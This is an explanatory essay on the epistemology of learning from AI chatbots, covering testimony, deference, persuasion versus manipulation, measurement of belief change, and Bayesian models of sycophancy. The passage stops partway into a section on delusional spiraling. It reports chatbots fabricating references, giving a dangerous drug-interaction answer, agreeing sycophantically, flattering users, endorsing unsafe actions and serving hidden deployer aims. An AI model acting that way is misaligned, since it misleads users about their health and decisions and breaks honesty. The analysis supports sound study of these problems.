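# How people's beliefs change when they learn from more capable AI systems

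## What it means to depend on a better-informed speaker

People learn most of what they believe from others. A doctor tells them the state of their arteries, and a friend tells them who won last night's game. They could check only a small part of what they are told. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, more and more of this learning has come from AI chatbots, which answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose, often better than the person asking could. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists now study when these conversations leave people better informed or misled, and how.

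In a test reported by MedCity News (2023), researchers asked ChatGPT whether a patient could take Paxlovid, Pfizer's antiviral pill for Covid-19, with verapamil, a drug that lowers blood pressure. ChatGPT answered that the two do not interact, although the combination can lower blood pressure dangerously. Suppose a man who takes verapamil and knows no pharmacology had asked the same question. The answer reads well, so he might take both drugs. Only a quarter of ChatGPT's answers in the test satisfied the researchers. They asked for references every time, but ChatGPT gave them in only eight answers, and it had made them up.

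The speaker could have answered his question in several ways. One is to give evidence, by explaining how one drug slows the breakdown of the other and pointing him to the leaflet in the box, where he can read the warning himself. A bare "yes, that's fine" gives him only the speaker's word. The framing of an answer can also affect what he decides. "Most people take both without trouble" and "some people faint" could describe the same facts and still lead him to different decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites evidence that patients choose an operation more readily when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% fatality rate.

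An answer can also plant an assumption that the reader never examines. BenefitsPRO's *Bad medicine?* (2023) paraphrases ChatGPT's answer in the same test as "no interactions had been reported". A reader will probably assume that this came from a search of the reports, though the sentence doesn't mention one. Real answers combine all of these effects. An invented reference is a particularly bad combination because it looks like evidence but persuades only a reader who trusts it.

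### Testimony, dependence and deference

The man's belief rests on testimony, a statement that a listener believes because the speaker says so. Textbooks and casual remarks both count. Whether a program can testify depends on the definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out several. C. A. J. Coady required, among other things, that the statement be evidence for what it states and that the speaker have the relevant competence or credentials. Critics answered that a hopelessly unreliable person still testifies when he makes a claim, even if the claim is evidence of nothing. Jennifer Lackey distinguished two kinds of testimony. Speaker testimony requires someone who intends to convey the information, while hearer testimony requires only a hearer who reasonably takes the communication to convey it. Hearer testimony is enough for the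 man with the pills, since he forms his belief in the same way whether or not a language model can intend anything.

He is also epistemically dependent, which means that he holds a belief without having the reasons for it, which someone else has or could check. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) described a layperson who has not done the inquiry, is not competent to do it (and perhaps never could be), cannot judge the merits of the expert's evidence, and may not even understand it. Hardwig argued that the layperson's belief can still be rational if the layperson has good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons. The man has little basis for thinking so beyond the fluency of the prose.

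To defer to a speaker is to adopt their view because it is theirs, without judging the reasons for it. A person can depend on a source without deferring to it. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) distinguishes delegation, where a person has the AI system do the research but makes the decision, from offloading, where the person endorses a claim mainly because the system endorsed it. For example, a man delegates if he asks the system for the relevant passages of the Paxlovid leaflet and then decides for himself whether he can take it with his other medicines. In the paper's account, offloading begins when a person accepts the claim, continues when they act on it, and ends when it becomes settled among their other beliefs. If the man had offloaded the question, he might take it for granted a year later that Paxlovid can be taken with any medicine.

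Before deferring to a speaker, people check the speaker's competence and honesty and the plausibility of the claim. These checks are called epistemic vigilance. People relax them for an epistemic authority, someone much better placed than the listener to find the truth in some domain. On one view, an authority's word replaces the listener's own reasons, whereas anyone else's word only adds to the evidence. *Authoritative Testimony, Preemptive Reasons, and Opinionated Apprentices* (Leonard, 2025) raises a new problem for this view.

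### Persuasion, suggestion, manipulation and sycophancy

If the man had doubts and the conversation removed them through reasons he could inspect and reject, it persuaded him. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) uses "persuasion" in this sense. Suggestion conveys content through wording, framing, presupposition or repetition, as the phrase about unreported interactions did, and the listener never weighs that content as a reason. Suggestibility is how readily a person accepts such content, as measured by a stated test.

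Manipulation bypasses or deceives a person's judgement, usually for a purpose the person does not know. Suppose an online pharmacy runs the chatbot and has instructed it to stop customers cancelling orders. The chatbot's words might be exactly the same as before, but now they serve a purpose that the man cannot see. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) emphasises this kind of undisclosed objective, which the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. But manipulation is not always secret. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most people also call nagging and guilt trips manipulation, though both are hard to miss. Philosophers have not settled whether manipulation is essentially a matter of bypassing reason, trickery or pressure.

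Studies also use these words differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour. It calls the harmful part manipulation and open argument "rational persuasion". The narrower use of "persuasion", for open argument only, is worth keeping because otherwise "the model persuaded people" covers tricks as well as arguments.

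Now suppose the man writes, "I'm pretty sure these two are fine together, right?" If the model agrees with him but would have warned a neutral questioner, that is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Agreement is appropriate when the user is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels each user claim for validity, stakes and openness to separate proper agreement from agreement where the user needed correcting. A model can also flatter without agreeing, for example by praising the man for being so careful about his health and then telling him he is wrong. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) therefore treats praise and agreement as separate behaviours. Sycophancy differs from the pharmacy's trick mainly because it doesn't require anyone to have a hidden aim.

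### Believing and understanding

If the answer had been right and the man had learned not to combine the drugs, he would hold a true belief without understanding it. To understand it, he would have to see how the reasons fit together: one drug slows the removal of the other, so more of the second drug stays in his blood and his blood pressure falls further than his doctor planned. He could then start on new questions himself, such as why taking the pills a few hours apart might not help, or whether his wife's different blood-pressure tablet raises the same worry. Without that understanding, he has to ask each time. Hardwig used himself as an example, since he believed that relativity physics was correct but could not read the books and articles that supported the belief.

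Understanding something sometimes requires a person to reorganise the concepts they think with, which is called conceptual change. If the man had pictured each pill as doing its own job in its own organ, an extra fact would not be enough. He would need to start thinking of drugs as sharing one system that clears them from the body.

A good explanation can also make a person feel that they understand a subject when they understand little of it. Guingrich and colleagues describe a philosophy student who asks an AI system to explain Kant's maxims, feels that she has grasped them independently, and repeats arguments that her peers take for her own. The example is only an illustration, and they have no data on how often this happens. But it shows why asking people whether they understood is a poor test of understanding. A better test is to have them solve a new problem without the chatbot.

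### More capable at what?

A more capable interlocutor is a conversation partner who outperforms the listener on the question at hand, so that the listener cannot fully check the answers. The comparison depends on the listener and the question, not on general ability. When a chatbot gives the same answer about the drug verapamil to a patient and his pharmacist, it may be far more capable than the patient on that question but much less capable than the pharmacist.

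Chatbots' accuracy varies a good deal even among questions about medicines. In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, a test on Thai drug queries, ChatGPT was fully correct on general product information and adverse effects, but all three systems did poorly on children's medicines, herbal supplements and identifying drugs. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* reports mean accuracy of 92.7% for Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini on patients' questions about 20 oral cancer drugs, far above ChatGPT's results in 2023. Someone who gets a correct answer to an easy question has learned little about whether to trust the chatbot's answer about a herbal remedy.

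Patients also ask questions differently from the way examiners write them. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, chatbots working alone identified medical conditions with 95% accuracy, but accuracy fell below 35% when people described the same sort of scenario in conversation. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes two users given the same scenario. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had" and was told to go to the emergency room; the other left the phrase out and was told to take aspirin and stay home. Andrew Bean, one of the researchers, told OPB that doctors train to ask for what patients leave out. The man with the pills might have asked only whether Paxlovid is safe, and never mentioned verapamil.

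The ChatGPT of 2023 was no better informed on his actual question than he was, but he still depended on it. Listeners become dependent when they can't check what a speaker says, and in that position they usually can't tell a more capable speaker from one that only sounds more capable.

### How an AI speaker differs from a human expert

A pharmacist with a queue has limited time for questions, but a chatbot will answer the twentieth follow-up at three in the morning, at the same length as the first. This helps someone trying to understand a drug interaction, but it also lets them keep asking until the answer changes. SYCON Bench, a benchmark described in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measures how quickly a model gives up its position under sustained pressure. Using a chatbot can also cost less. Simon reports an estimate that political campaigns spend $48 to $75 per persuaded voter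 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

A chatbot's errors can also reach more people than a pharmacist's. A pharmacist who is wrong about verapamil misinforms the customers of one shop. Most chatbot users, as Guingrich and colleagues observe, talk to one of a very few models, so an update to one of them could push beliefs in the same direction across a whole population. The headache example is a reason for some caution, since two people with the same problem may get different answers from one model. But widely shared errors are a more serious prospect than they were when people got advice from thousands of different pharmacists.

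The pharmacist also has a licence and a local reputation to lose. A chatbot's developer has a reputation too, but the chatbot itself has nothing to lose in a single conversation. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of work on monitoring drug harms, cites the conclusion of Montastruc and colleagues that current models are fluent but lack the regulatory accountability the work requires. Listeners reasonably take fluent technical language as a sign of competence in a person, because it usually reflects years of study, but it is a much weaker sign in a language model.

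Finally, developers train these systems partly on approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare candidate answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A rater who cannot check the pharmacology can still judge tone, clarity and whether the answer agrees with him. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) credits Perez and colleagues with the early evidence, from 2022, that models trained this way became less truthful as they grew larger. Human experts like approval too, so this is a difference of degree, but it may be considerable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites work on personal advice in which AI systems endorsed users' actions more often than humans did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

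### How researchers measure a change of belief

Researchers usually measure beliefs by asking people about them. Participants rate a claim, such as "it is safe to take verapamil with Paxlovid", from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true) before the conversation and again afterwards. Dividing the rating by 100 gives a credence, which is a degree of confidence written as a number from 0 to 1. Belief revision is any change in a belief or credence after new information. A move from 40 to 50 on the rating scale is a rise of 10 points, but an increase of 25%. When the outcome is a share of people, the unit is the percentage point, so a rise from 30% to 42% in the share willing to take both pills is a rise of 12 percentage points.

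People's ratings drift when they answer the same question twice, and ten minutes with a friendly chatbot may affect their answers on any subject. Experimenters therefore randomly assign some participants to a control group, which often chats with the system about an unrelated subject, and subtract that group's change from the main group's. If the main group rises by 7 points and the control group by 2, the effect is 5 points. The size of the effect can depend on what the control group does. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that favoured one side, while the other participants talked for at least five turns with a model instructed to argue for one side. Their comparison measures how much more conversation changes ratings than one-sided reading does, which could be much less than the difference between that conversation and a chat about an unrelated subject.

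To compare results measured on different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a 5-point effect is 0.2 standard deviations. If people largely agree and the standard deviation is only 10 points, the same effect is 0.5 standard deviations. Simon reports an average shift of around 10 points in what is probably the largest public study of political conversations with AI.

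An average can hide important differences in how people's beliefs change. Suppose 100 people start at 40 on the claim about the two drugs, and anyone who ends above 50 takes both.

| What happens | Average shift | People who take both drugs |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 rise by 5, to 45 | 5 points | 0 |
| 10 rise by 50, to 90; the other 90 stay at 40 | 5 points | 10 |
| 60 rise by 15, to 55; the other 40 fall by 10, to 30 | 5 points | 60 |

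All three outcomes would look the same in a paper that reported only the average change. They differ in the standard deviation of the individual changes (0, 15 and about 12 points) and in the number of people who crossed the midpoint.

A rating also doesn't record why a belief changed. The man might reach 85 because he followed an argument, because he trusted the speaker or because a phrase swayed him without his noticing. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy because participants may have met both kinds of influence in one conversation. They add tasks that ask for a commitment, including one of money, because moving a slider commits participants to nothing. Other researchers ask for the rating again some weeks later to see how much of the shift has lasted. That later rating is the one that matters for a voter months away from an election,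 but the immediate rating matters more for the man with the two prescriptions because he takes his pills tonight.

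## Philosophical arguments about when deference is justified

The man who asked about Paxlovid and verapamil had no way to check the answer. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about when a listener is justified in believing a speaker, and since the 1980s about what changes when the speaker knows far more than the listener. They mostly had human speakers in mind, so although some of their arguments apply just as well to a chatbot, others depend on facts about people.

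### Does trust need a reason?

David Hume wrote that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from what others report (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*). He thought that people believe reports because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. This view, called reductionism, holds that a listener needs independent reasons to trust a speaker, and that those reasons ultimately rest on what the listener has seen and remembered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of the main motives for reductionism is the worry about gullibility.

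O'Brien (2020) distinguishes global from local reductionism in *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony*. Global reductionists require evidence that testimony in general is reliable, while local reductionists require evidence about the particular speaker on the particular occasion. Elizabeth Fricker, who defends a local version, expects listeners to watch for signs that a speaker is dishonest or doesn't know enough about the subject.

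Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid thought that trust comes before evidence. He argued that people are born with tendencies to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that children trust most although they have the least evidence. C. A. J. Coady later attacked Hume's account directly. Nobody has personally checked more than a small fraction of the reports they rely on, and most of what they would use to check the rest also came from other people. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady concluded that testimony is a basic source of knowledge, much like perception or memory. On this view, listeners may believe what they are told until they find a reason to doubt it.

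Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was not convinced that the evidence is so scarce. A small child hears adults talk about the furry cat or the toy under the piano and can see that they are looking at it. So from very early on she has some evidence that people talk about things they are in a position to know.

Rebus Community's *Social Epistemology* sets out a two-step reductionist argument for trusting testimony. People tend to follow norms that require them to have evidence for what they assert, so an assertion is evidence that the speaker has evidence. Evidence that someone has evidence for a claim is itself evidence for the claim. A lifetime of listening to people supports the first step for human speakers, but it does little to support it for language models. Reid's argument has the same gap, because it relies on an inborn human tendency to tell the truth. Tyler Burge defends a broader default,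 which entitles a person to accept anything intelligible that is presented as true unless he has stronger reasons not to, and a chatbot's answer would seem to qualify.

The choice of default may matter little in practice. Goldman imagines someone resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while a voice nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. He has some right to believe the voice, but loses it when he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A user who learns that ChatGPT made up its references is in a similar position. Once he knows that chatbots can do this, both sides would expect him to look for evidence about the one he is using.

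### Why thinking for oneself can be less rational

Hardwig argued against Kant's advice to think for oneself. A person who followed it on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs, because there is more relevant evidence than anyone could gather in a lifetime. Hardwig thought that even someone who deferred to a lesser expert by mistake would get a better opinion than his own. He concluded that patients should not read up on an illness and then diagnose themselves. A patient can raise an objection, but the doctor has to judge whether it is a good one, and the patient may have to accept that it is bad even though it still seems good to him.

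Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors that reported an experiment on charmed particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was reached.

Hardwig allowed a layperson to refuse to defer if he has reason to think that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to him than to another expert, who can test the argument without considering the motive. Where the best experts disagree, Hardwig thought the layperson should suspend judgment or admit that he is choosing on non-rational grounds.

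Hardwig's argument gives the man a good reason to prefer pharmacology to his own guesses, but it gives him a reason to prefer the chatbot only so far as he has grounds to think that it passes pharmacology on accurately. Hardwig's layperson needs good reasons to believe that the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry, and a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who holds the evidence. ChatGPT has not run a drug trial. When it answers correctly about verapamil, it passes on what pharmacologists found, and the man depends on them through it. When it makes up a reference, no one at the end of the chain holds the evidence, and he can't tell this from the answer alone.

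### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman thought that a layperson could do better than trust experts blindly. He considered a case in which two apparent experts disagree and the novice has no opinions on the subject that would help him choose between them. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that might still help: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, the experts' interests, and their track records. A chatbot user usually gets only one answer, so to make such a comparison he would first have to find a second opinion, perhaps by asking a pharmacist.

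Novices struggle to judge arguments directly because they can't assess the technical premises. But they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman treats this as a fallible sign of greater expertise. He gives less weight to speed and smoothness, because a well-coached witness has both. Chatbots reply quickly and smoothly to almost any objection, whether or not the replies are correct, and a user can get the same model to write a polished case for each side. This kind of evidence probably loses the most value when the speaker is a machine.

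A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the first expert is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone, and neither does a follower who repeats him 80% of the time regardless of the truth. Two chatbots are less closely linked than a guru and his follower, but they may have learned from much of the same text or found the same web page, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between a chatbot and a pharmacist who looked up the drug separately.

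Degrees and licences count as appraisals because people who know the field award them. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is a test score. But chatbots that identify medical conditions well on their own can do badly in conversation, as Science News reported, so a patient who had seen only the test score would trust them too much.

Goldman cites a study of cancer-drug research to show how interests can bias experts. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Chatbot users can find out which company built the system and guess that the company wants them to come back. But they usually can't read the instructions added by a business that deploys the chatbot, such as an online pharmacy. They are also unlikely to see the model's tendency to agree with them as a bias they should discount, because the agreement looks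 like confirmation.

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. He argued that novices can check some of an expert's claims, even in a field they don't know, because those claims become easy to check later. In 2000 only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a car owner who knows nothing about engines can tell whether a mechanic's repair worked.

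This carries over well to chatbots when users can see the results, such as whether a spreadsheet formula gives the right total. It carries over much less well to the pills. If the man takes both and feels fine, he has learned little, because many people would feel fine after bad advice. If he gets dizzy a week later and falls, he may not connect the fall to the pills. Developers also replace their models, so the good record he remembers might belong to a system he no longer uses.

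### Should an authority's word replace one's own reasons?

Even if the man has found a real authority, he still has to decide how much weight to give his own reasons. Linda Zagzebski argues that he should give them none. On her view, when a person realises that an authority believes something, he should believe it too, and the authority's belief should replace all his other reasons for or against it. Philosophers call this preemption. *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016) describes her argument as an extension of Joseph Raz's account of political authority.

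Her main support is the track-record argument. A user might consult an authority that is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and reject its answer only on 10 where his own reasons seem better. If the authority was right on 7 of those 10, he loses 7 correct answers and gains 3. He ends up with 86 correct answers, when he would have had 90 if he had ignored his own reasons.

If he had picked the 10 questions at random, the authority would on average have been right on 9 of them, and his total would have been 82. His 86 therefore shows some skill at spotting the authority's mistakes, but not enough to beat its 90. If he overrides it on *n* questions and it was right on *r* of them, he scores 90 + *n* − 2*r*, so overriding raises his score only if the authority was wrong on more than half of the questions he chose. Improving on the authority is even harder when questions have many possible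 answers, because he can replace a wrong dose with another wrong dose.

But if he has evidence that the authority lacked, and the authority was right on only 3 of the 10, then he loses 3 and gains 7 by overriding it, and his total rises to 94. So whether he should override depends on how good he is at recognising when he knows something relevant that the authority doesn't.

Critics of preemption think that people are sometimes good at weighing an authority's word alongside their own reasons. They defend total evidence views, on which the authority's word carries great weight but is added to the listener's other reasons. Dormandy argues that belief based on both, when the listener combines them properly, can be as good a route to truth as preemption and in some ways better. Jennifer Lackey worries that people who have learned to trust the wrong authorities will have little means of noticing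 the mistake if they set aside all their own reasons. Hexsel replies that a narrower form of preemption, which still allows disagreement in a limited range of cases, would not leave people defenseless against predatory authorities.

Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) raises a different problem, about cases where a person already agrees with the authority. Suppose a pharmacy student has worked out why two drugs interact, and then hears her professor say that they do. Under preemption, she should replace her own reasons with the professor's word. Her belief would stay the same, but it would no longer be based on her understanding of why the drugs interact.

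Defenders of preemption accept that it has limits. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, discusses a doctor who used to give sound advice but one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should stop treating her as an authority. Thomas Grundmann, who defends preemption, thinks that laypeople can spot such failures without any expertise in the field. They can notice that other authorities disagree, that the speaker has made a logical mistake, or that the claim implies something false in another subject. A chatbot user can run all of these checks. The user will then catch an answer that contradicts itself two paragraphs later, but would probably not have caught the wrong answer about verapamil, because it was short and consistent.

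### Lange's conditions for deferring to AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies the dispute to AI systems. Preemption looks especially attractive for them because some systems in narrow fields are more accurate than any human and don't tire, but Lange thinks the standard objections also become stronger. Users may assume that such a successful system already accounts for whatever they know. A system can also shape what they see in ways they don't notice. Many systems give a verdict without reasons, so a doctor who drops her own reasoning and accepts the output has no other reasoning to replace it. This last point fits an image classifier better than a chatbot, which gives reasons when asked, although they may not be the ones that produced the answer.

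Lange therefore prefers a total evidence view, on which a user should by default defer to a system with a well-established advantage. The user should withhold or reconsider that deference if the question falls outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. This view is closer to preemption than Lange's description of the system's output as one reason among others suggests, because the user should defer whenever none of the four conditions holds.

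The larger difficulty is whether a user can tell when these conditions hold. A system for reading chest X-rays may have a validated domain, and the radiologist who uses it knows that an ankle falls outside it. But a general chatbot answers questions about cancer drugs and herbal remedies in the same tone, and nothing on the screen shows where its accuracy drops. Recurring errors are also hard for one person to detect, because users see only their own conversations and would need to recognise the errors as errors. Published tests can help if users read them and the tests cover their kind of question.

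Disagreement is easier to find, because the man can ask a pharmacist or read the leaflet. He then has to decide whether the pharmacist is comparably reliable. This is Goldman's problem again, but the choice isn't difficult for a drug interaction, and if he gets a warning, he only has to call his doctor.

The condition about independent reasons seems the most promising, since people know a great deal about themselves that a chatbot doesn't. But they may not know which parts matter. A man who takes verapamil may ask only whether Paxlovid is safe, because he doesn't realise that the verapamil is relevant. If he does realise, adding that fact and asking again, as Lange suggests, is better than overriding the answer, because a capable system would then have his evidence as well as its own. The case for overriding is strongest when he can't put what he knows into words, or when he has told the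 system and its answer still doesn't take it into account.

Lange accepts that few current systems meet the requirements for artificial authority. Narrow medical imaging systems come closest, provided they have passed rigorous clinical tests and clinicians can question odd results. The account gives reasonably clear guidance to a hospital buying such a system. It offers much less to people using a chatbot alone, because they would have to monitor the reliability of a system they consulted because they couldn't answer the question themselves.

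### Is a chatbot's answer testimony at all?

Much of this assumes that a chatbot can take the place of a human speaker. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, points out that most definitions of testimony require an intention to communicate, which present systems probably lack. Ori Freiman places AI output between human testimony and instrument readings, and calls it quasi-testimony. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts that AI can give testimony and argues that the intermediate category is unnecessary. Bell would keep the definition but treat a chatbot *as if* it were a human testifier whenever the comparison helps to answer a question, as scientists do with models.

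The choice of category matters most on one theory of why testimony justifies belief. Jäger describes accounts on which a speaker also invites trust or offers an assurance, so the listener can refer any challenge back to the speaker. A chatbot will respond to challenges at any length, but it's doubtful that it can take responsibility for having been believed. If assurance is what entitles people to trust each other, chatbot users lack that basis for trust. They would need evidence that the chatbot is usually right, as they would with a thermometer.

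Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI system can be an epistemic authority. Rico Hauswald argues that some systems can. Lange agrees, arguing that an authority has to be in a better position to get the truth but does not need to have beliefs. Moti Mizrahi rejects the idea of artificial authorities. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems are not experts because an expert has to understand the subject, and a system that merely predicts accurately does not. On this view, a person who uses the system well can form a hybrid with it, and the hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. A pharmacist using a good drug interaction checker could be part of such a hybrid, but the view does not make a chatbot an expert or an authority when a patient consults it alone.

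Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe a language model as a system that moves from word to word along learned probabilities and forms no beliefs about the world. They argue that nothing in that process separates a true continuation from a false one. They call the result of relying on such systems "epistemia", a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation and the user gets "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment".

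Their account of the mechanism is controversial, and even if it is right, it doesn't show how often the answers are wrong. They say that a model's output is grounded when its probabilities happen to coincide with the facts. Gemini's answers to patients' questions about oral cancer drugs were highly accurate, so on that subject they coincided very often. A patient deciding whether to rely on an answer needs to know how often the model is right about his kind of question, and he can't learn that from a theory of text generation. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, takes this approach. It sets aside whether AI systems have beliefs and bases trust on competence that people can verify, claims that people can test, and intellectually responsible behaviour.

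The part of the epistemia thesis about users is more persuasive. A search engine returns a list of documents, and the user has to choose among them. A chatbot returns one answer, so comparing sources becomes an extra task that the user can skip. This doesn't show that people who used search engines compared the documents carefully, or that people who use chatbots never compare sources.

### Knowledge without understanding

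Even a perfectly reliable speaker may be unable to give a listener everything the listener wants. Hardwig imagines an eminent physicist telling him that a quark is a fundamental particle. He checks the physicist's credentials and finds that no one's are better, but he doesn't know what a quark is. Hardwig leaves readers to choose between two views of whether he now knows that quarks are fundamental particles. They can say that people sometimes know things without having the evidence, and perhaps without fully understanding them, or that the community knows this but Hardwig on his own doesn't.

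In a related argument about moral testimony, Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to move her father into a care home against his wishes, and it says yes. If the chatbot is reliable, she might come to know that the move would be wrong. To have moral understanding in Hills's sense, she would also have to be able to explain why, draw the conclusion from the reasons herself, and judge a similar case, such as one in which her father was a danger to his neighbours. Hills thinks this matters because people should be able to act well for the right reasons and justify themselves to others, and the chatbot's answer alone would be a poor justification to give the woman's father.

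Some people find deferring on moral questions no stranger than deferring on questions about drugs, especially when the adviser is wiser than they are. The argument against moral deference also applies more to bare verdicts than to explanations. A chatbot could set out the considerations on each side and ask a user which she finds convincing. She would then weigh them herself, with help, and might understand the matter better afterwards.

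### Does belief offloading differ from ordinary testimony?

Guingrich and colleagues claim to have identified a form of dependence that goes beyond ordinary testimony. They say it requires the three stages of belief offloading: uptake (accepting the claim), formation (reasoning from it or acting on it) and integration (keeping it as a settled belief). Uptake requires the person to adopt the belief at least partly because of the system's output, including how the system framed or recommended the claim.

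The main example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a language model where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. He keeps shopping there and comes to be seen as rather posh, although he would have chosen the cheaper ALDI if he had thought about his own priorities. If he had asked the model to compare the two shops and then chosen for himself, he would have delegated only the search.

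Human testimony can also meet the uptake condition, which is supposed to separate offloading from testimony. The condition rests on the idea that a human testifier passes on a belief, whereas the model generates or frames a claim that the user would not have produced independently. But human speakers often generate such claims too. A pharmacist who has never met a particular combination of drugs can work out the risk and tell a customer, who would never have thought of it. If he believes her, leaves the pills untaken, and avoids the combination for the rest of his life, he has met all three conditions. The newcomer would also have met them if a colleague had recommended Waitrose. The paper's general definition seems to include the pharmacist as well, since it counts agents and institutions among the external resources onto which people can offload beliefs.

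The definition of offloading is also inconsistent with the later discussion. The definition requires all three conditions, but in the discussion uptake and formation may be enough, with integration marking the point where offloading becomes stable. An experimenter could observe offloading in one afternoon if the first two conditions are enough, but would have to find the same people again weeks later if integration is also required.

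The paper makes a more useful distinction between learning a belief from a source and relying on that source to maintain it. Someone who relies on an AI system to maintain a belief holds it only as long as the system keeps affirming it, and revises it whenever the system's answer changes. Most people don't treat what a pharmacist told them this way. They remember it, and it may later conflict with something else they learn. But some people have always gone back to a priest or a parent to find out what to believe, so this too is a difference of degree. Chatbots could make this reliance more common because they are always available.

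Whether they do is an empirical question, as are the other questions these arguments depend on. Zagzebski's argument is a good one only for users who override an authority mostly when the authority is right rather than when it is wrong. Lange's conditions protect people who notice when the conditions apply. Finding out how often real users check an answer, and how their accuracy changes when they reject one, requires observing them.

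## Formal models of how a reasonable listener can be misled

A man who consults a chatbot and becomes sure that he can take Paxlovid with verapamil may have reasoned badly, or he may have reasoned well from a wrong idea of how the chatbot chooses its answers. These two cases are hard to tell apart by watching people, so researchers build mathematical models of a listener who never makes an error in reasoning and work out whether that listener can still be misled.

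### What one assertion is worth

Most of these models define good reasoning by Bayes' rule, which gives the credence a person should have after seeing new evidence. The rule is simplest when written in odds. A credence of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4, because the claim is four times as likely to be false as true.

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

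The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the man's credence that the two drugs are safe together is 0.2, and he asks a source that asserts 90% of true claims of this kind and 10% of false ones. The source says the drugs are safe. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so his odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, which is a credence of about 0.69. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such claims, 20 are true, and the source asserts 18 of them. It also asserts 8 of the 80 false ones, so 18 of its 26 assertions are true.

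He then asks a second chatbot, which agrees. If he treats this as independent evidence, he multiplies his odds by 9 again and reaches about 0.95. But if the second chatbot has only read the same web page and would have agreed in any case, its answer adds nothing and he should stay at 0.69. If it copies the first source 80% of the time and otherwise judges independently with the same accuracy, he should rise only to about 0.73.

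Now suppose that he opens the first conversation by writing that the two drugs are probably fine, and that the source echoes him half the time and otherwise answers as before. It will then assert the claim 95% of the time when it is true and 55% of the time when it is false. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.7, and the correct credence is about 0.30. If he doesn't know about the echoing, he will still move to 0.69, because he is calculating correctly from a wrong assumption about the source.

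Batista and Griffiths (2026) extended this idea to a whole conversation in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In their model, a chatbot supplies examples that fit whatever the user has suggested. A woman who suspects that coffee causes her headaches would hear about people whose headaches stopped when they gave it up. Batista and Griffiths proved that the average credence across users does not change, while each user grows more certain. If 100 users start with a credence of 0.2 in a claim and voice the claim or its denial in proportion to that credence, about 20 will end up nearly certain that it is true and 80 nearly certain that it is false, whatever the facts are. If the examples were drawn fairly from the world, all 100 would approach the truth. The result depends on users assuming that the examples are a fair sample. In an experiment with 557 people, an ordinary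 chatbot seemed to have this kind of effect.

### The delusional-spiraling model

Some chatbot users have become extremely confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations, a pattern researchers call delusional spiraling. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum, 2026) models this pattern.

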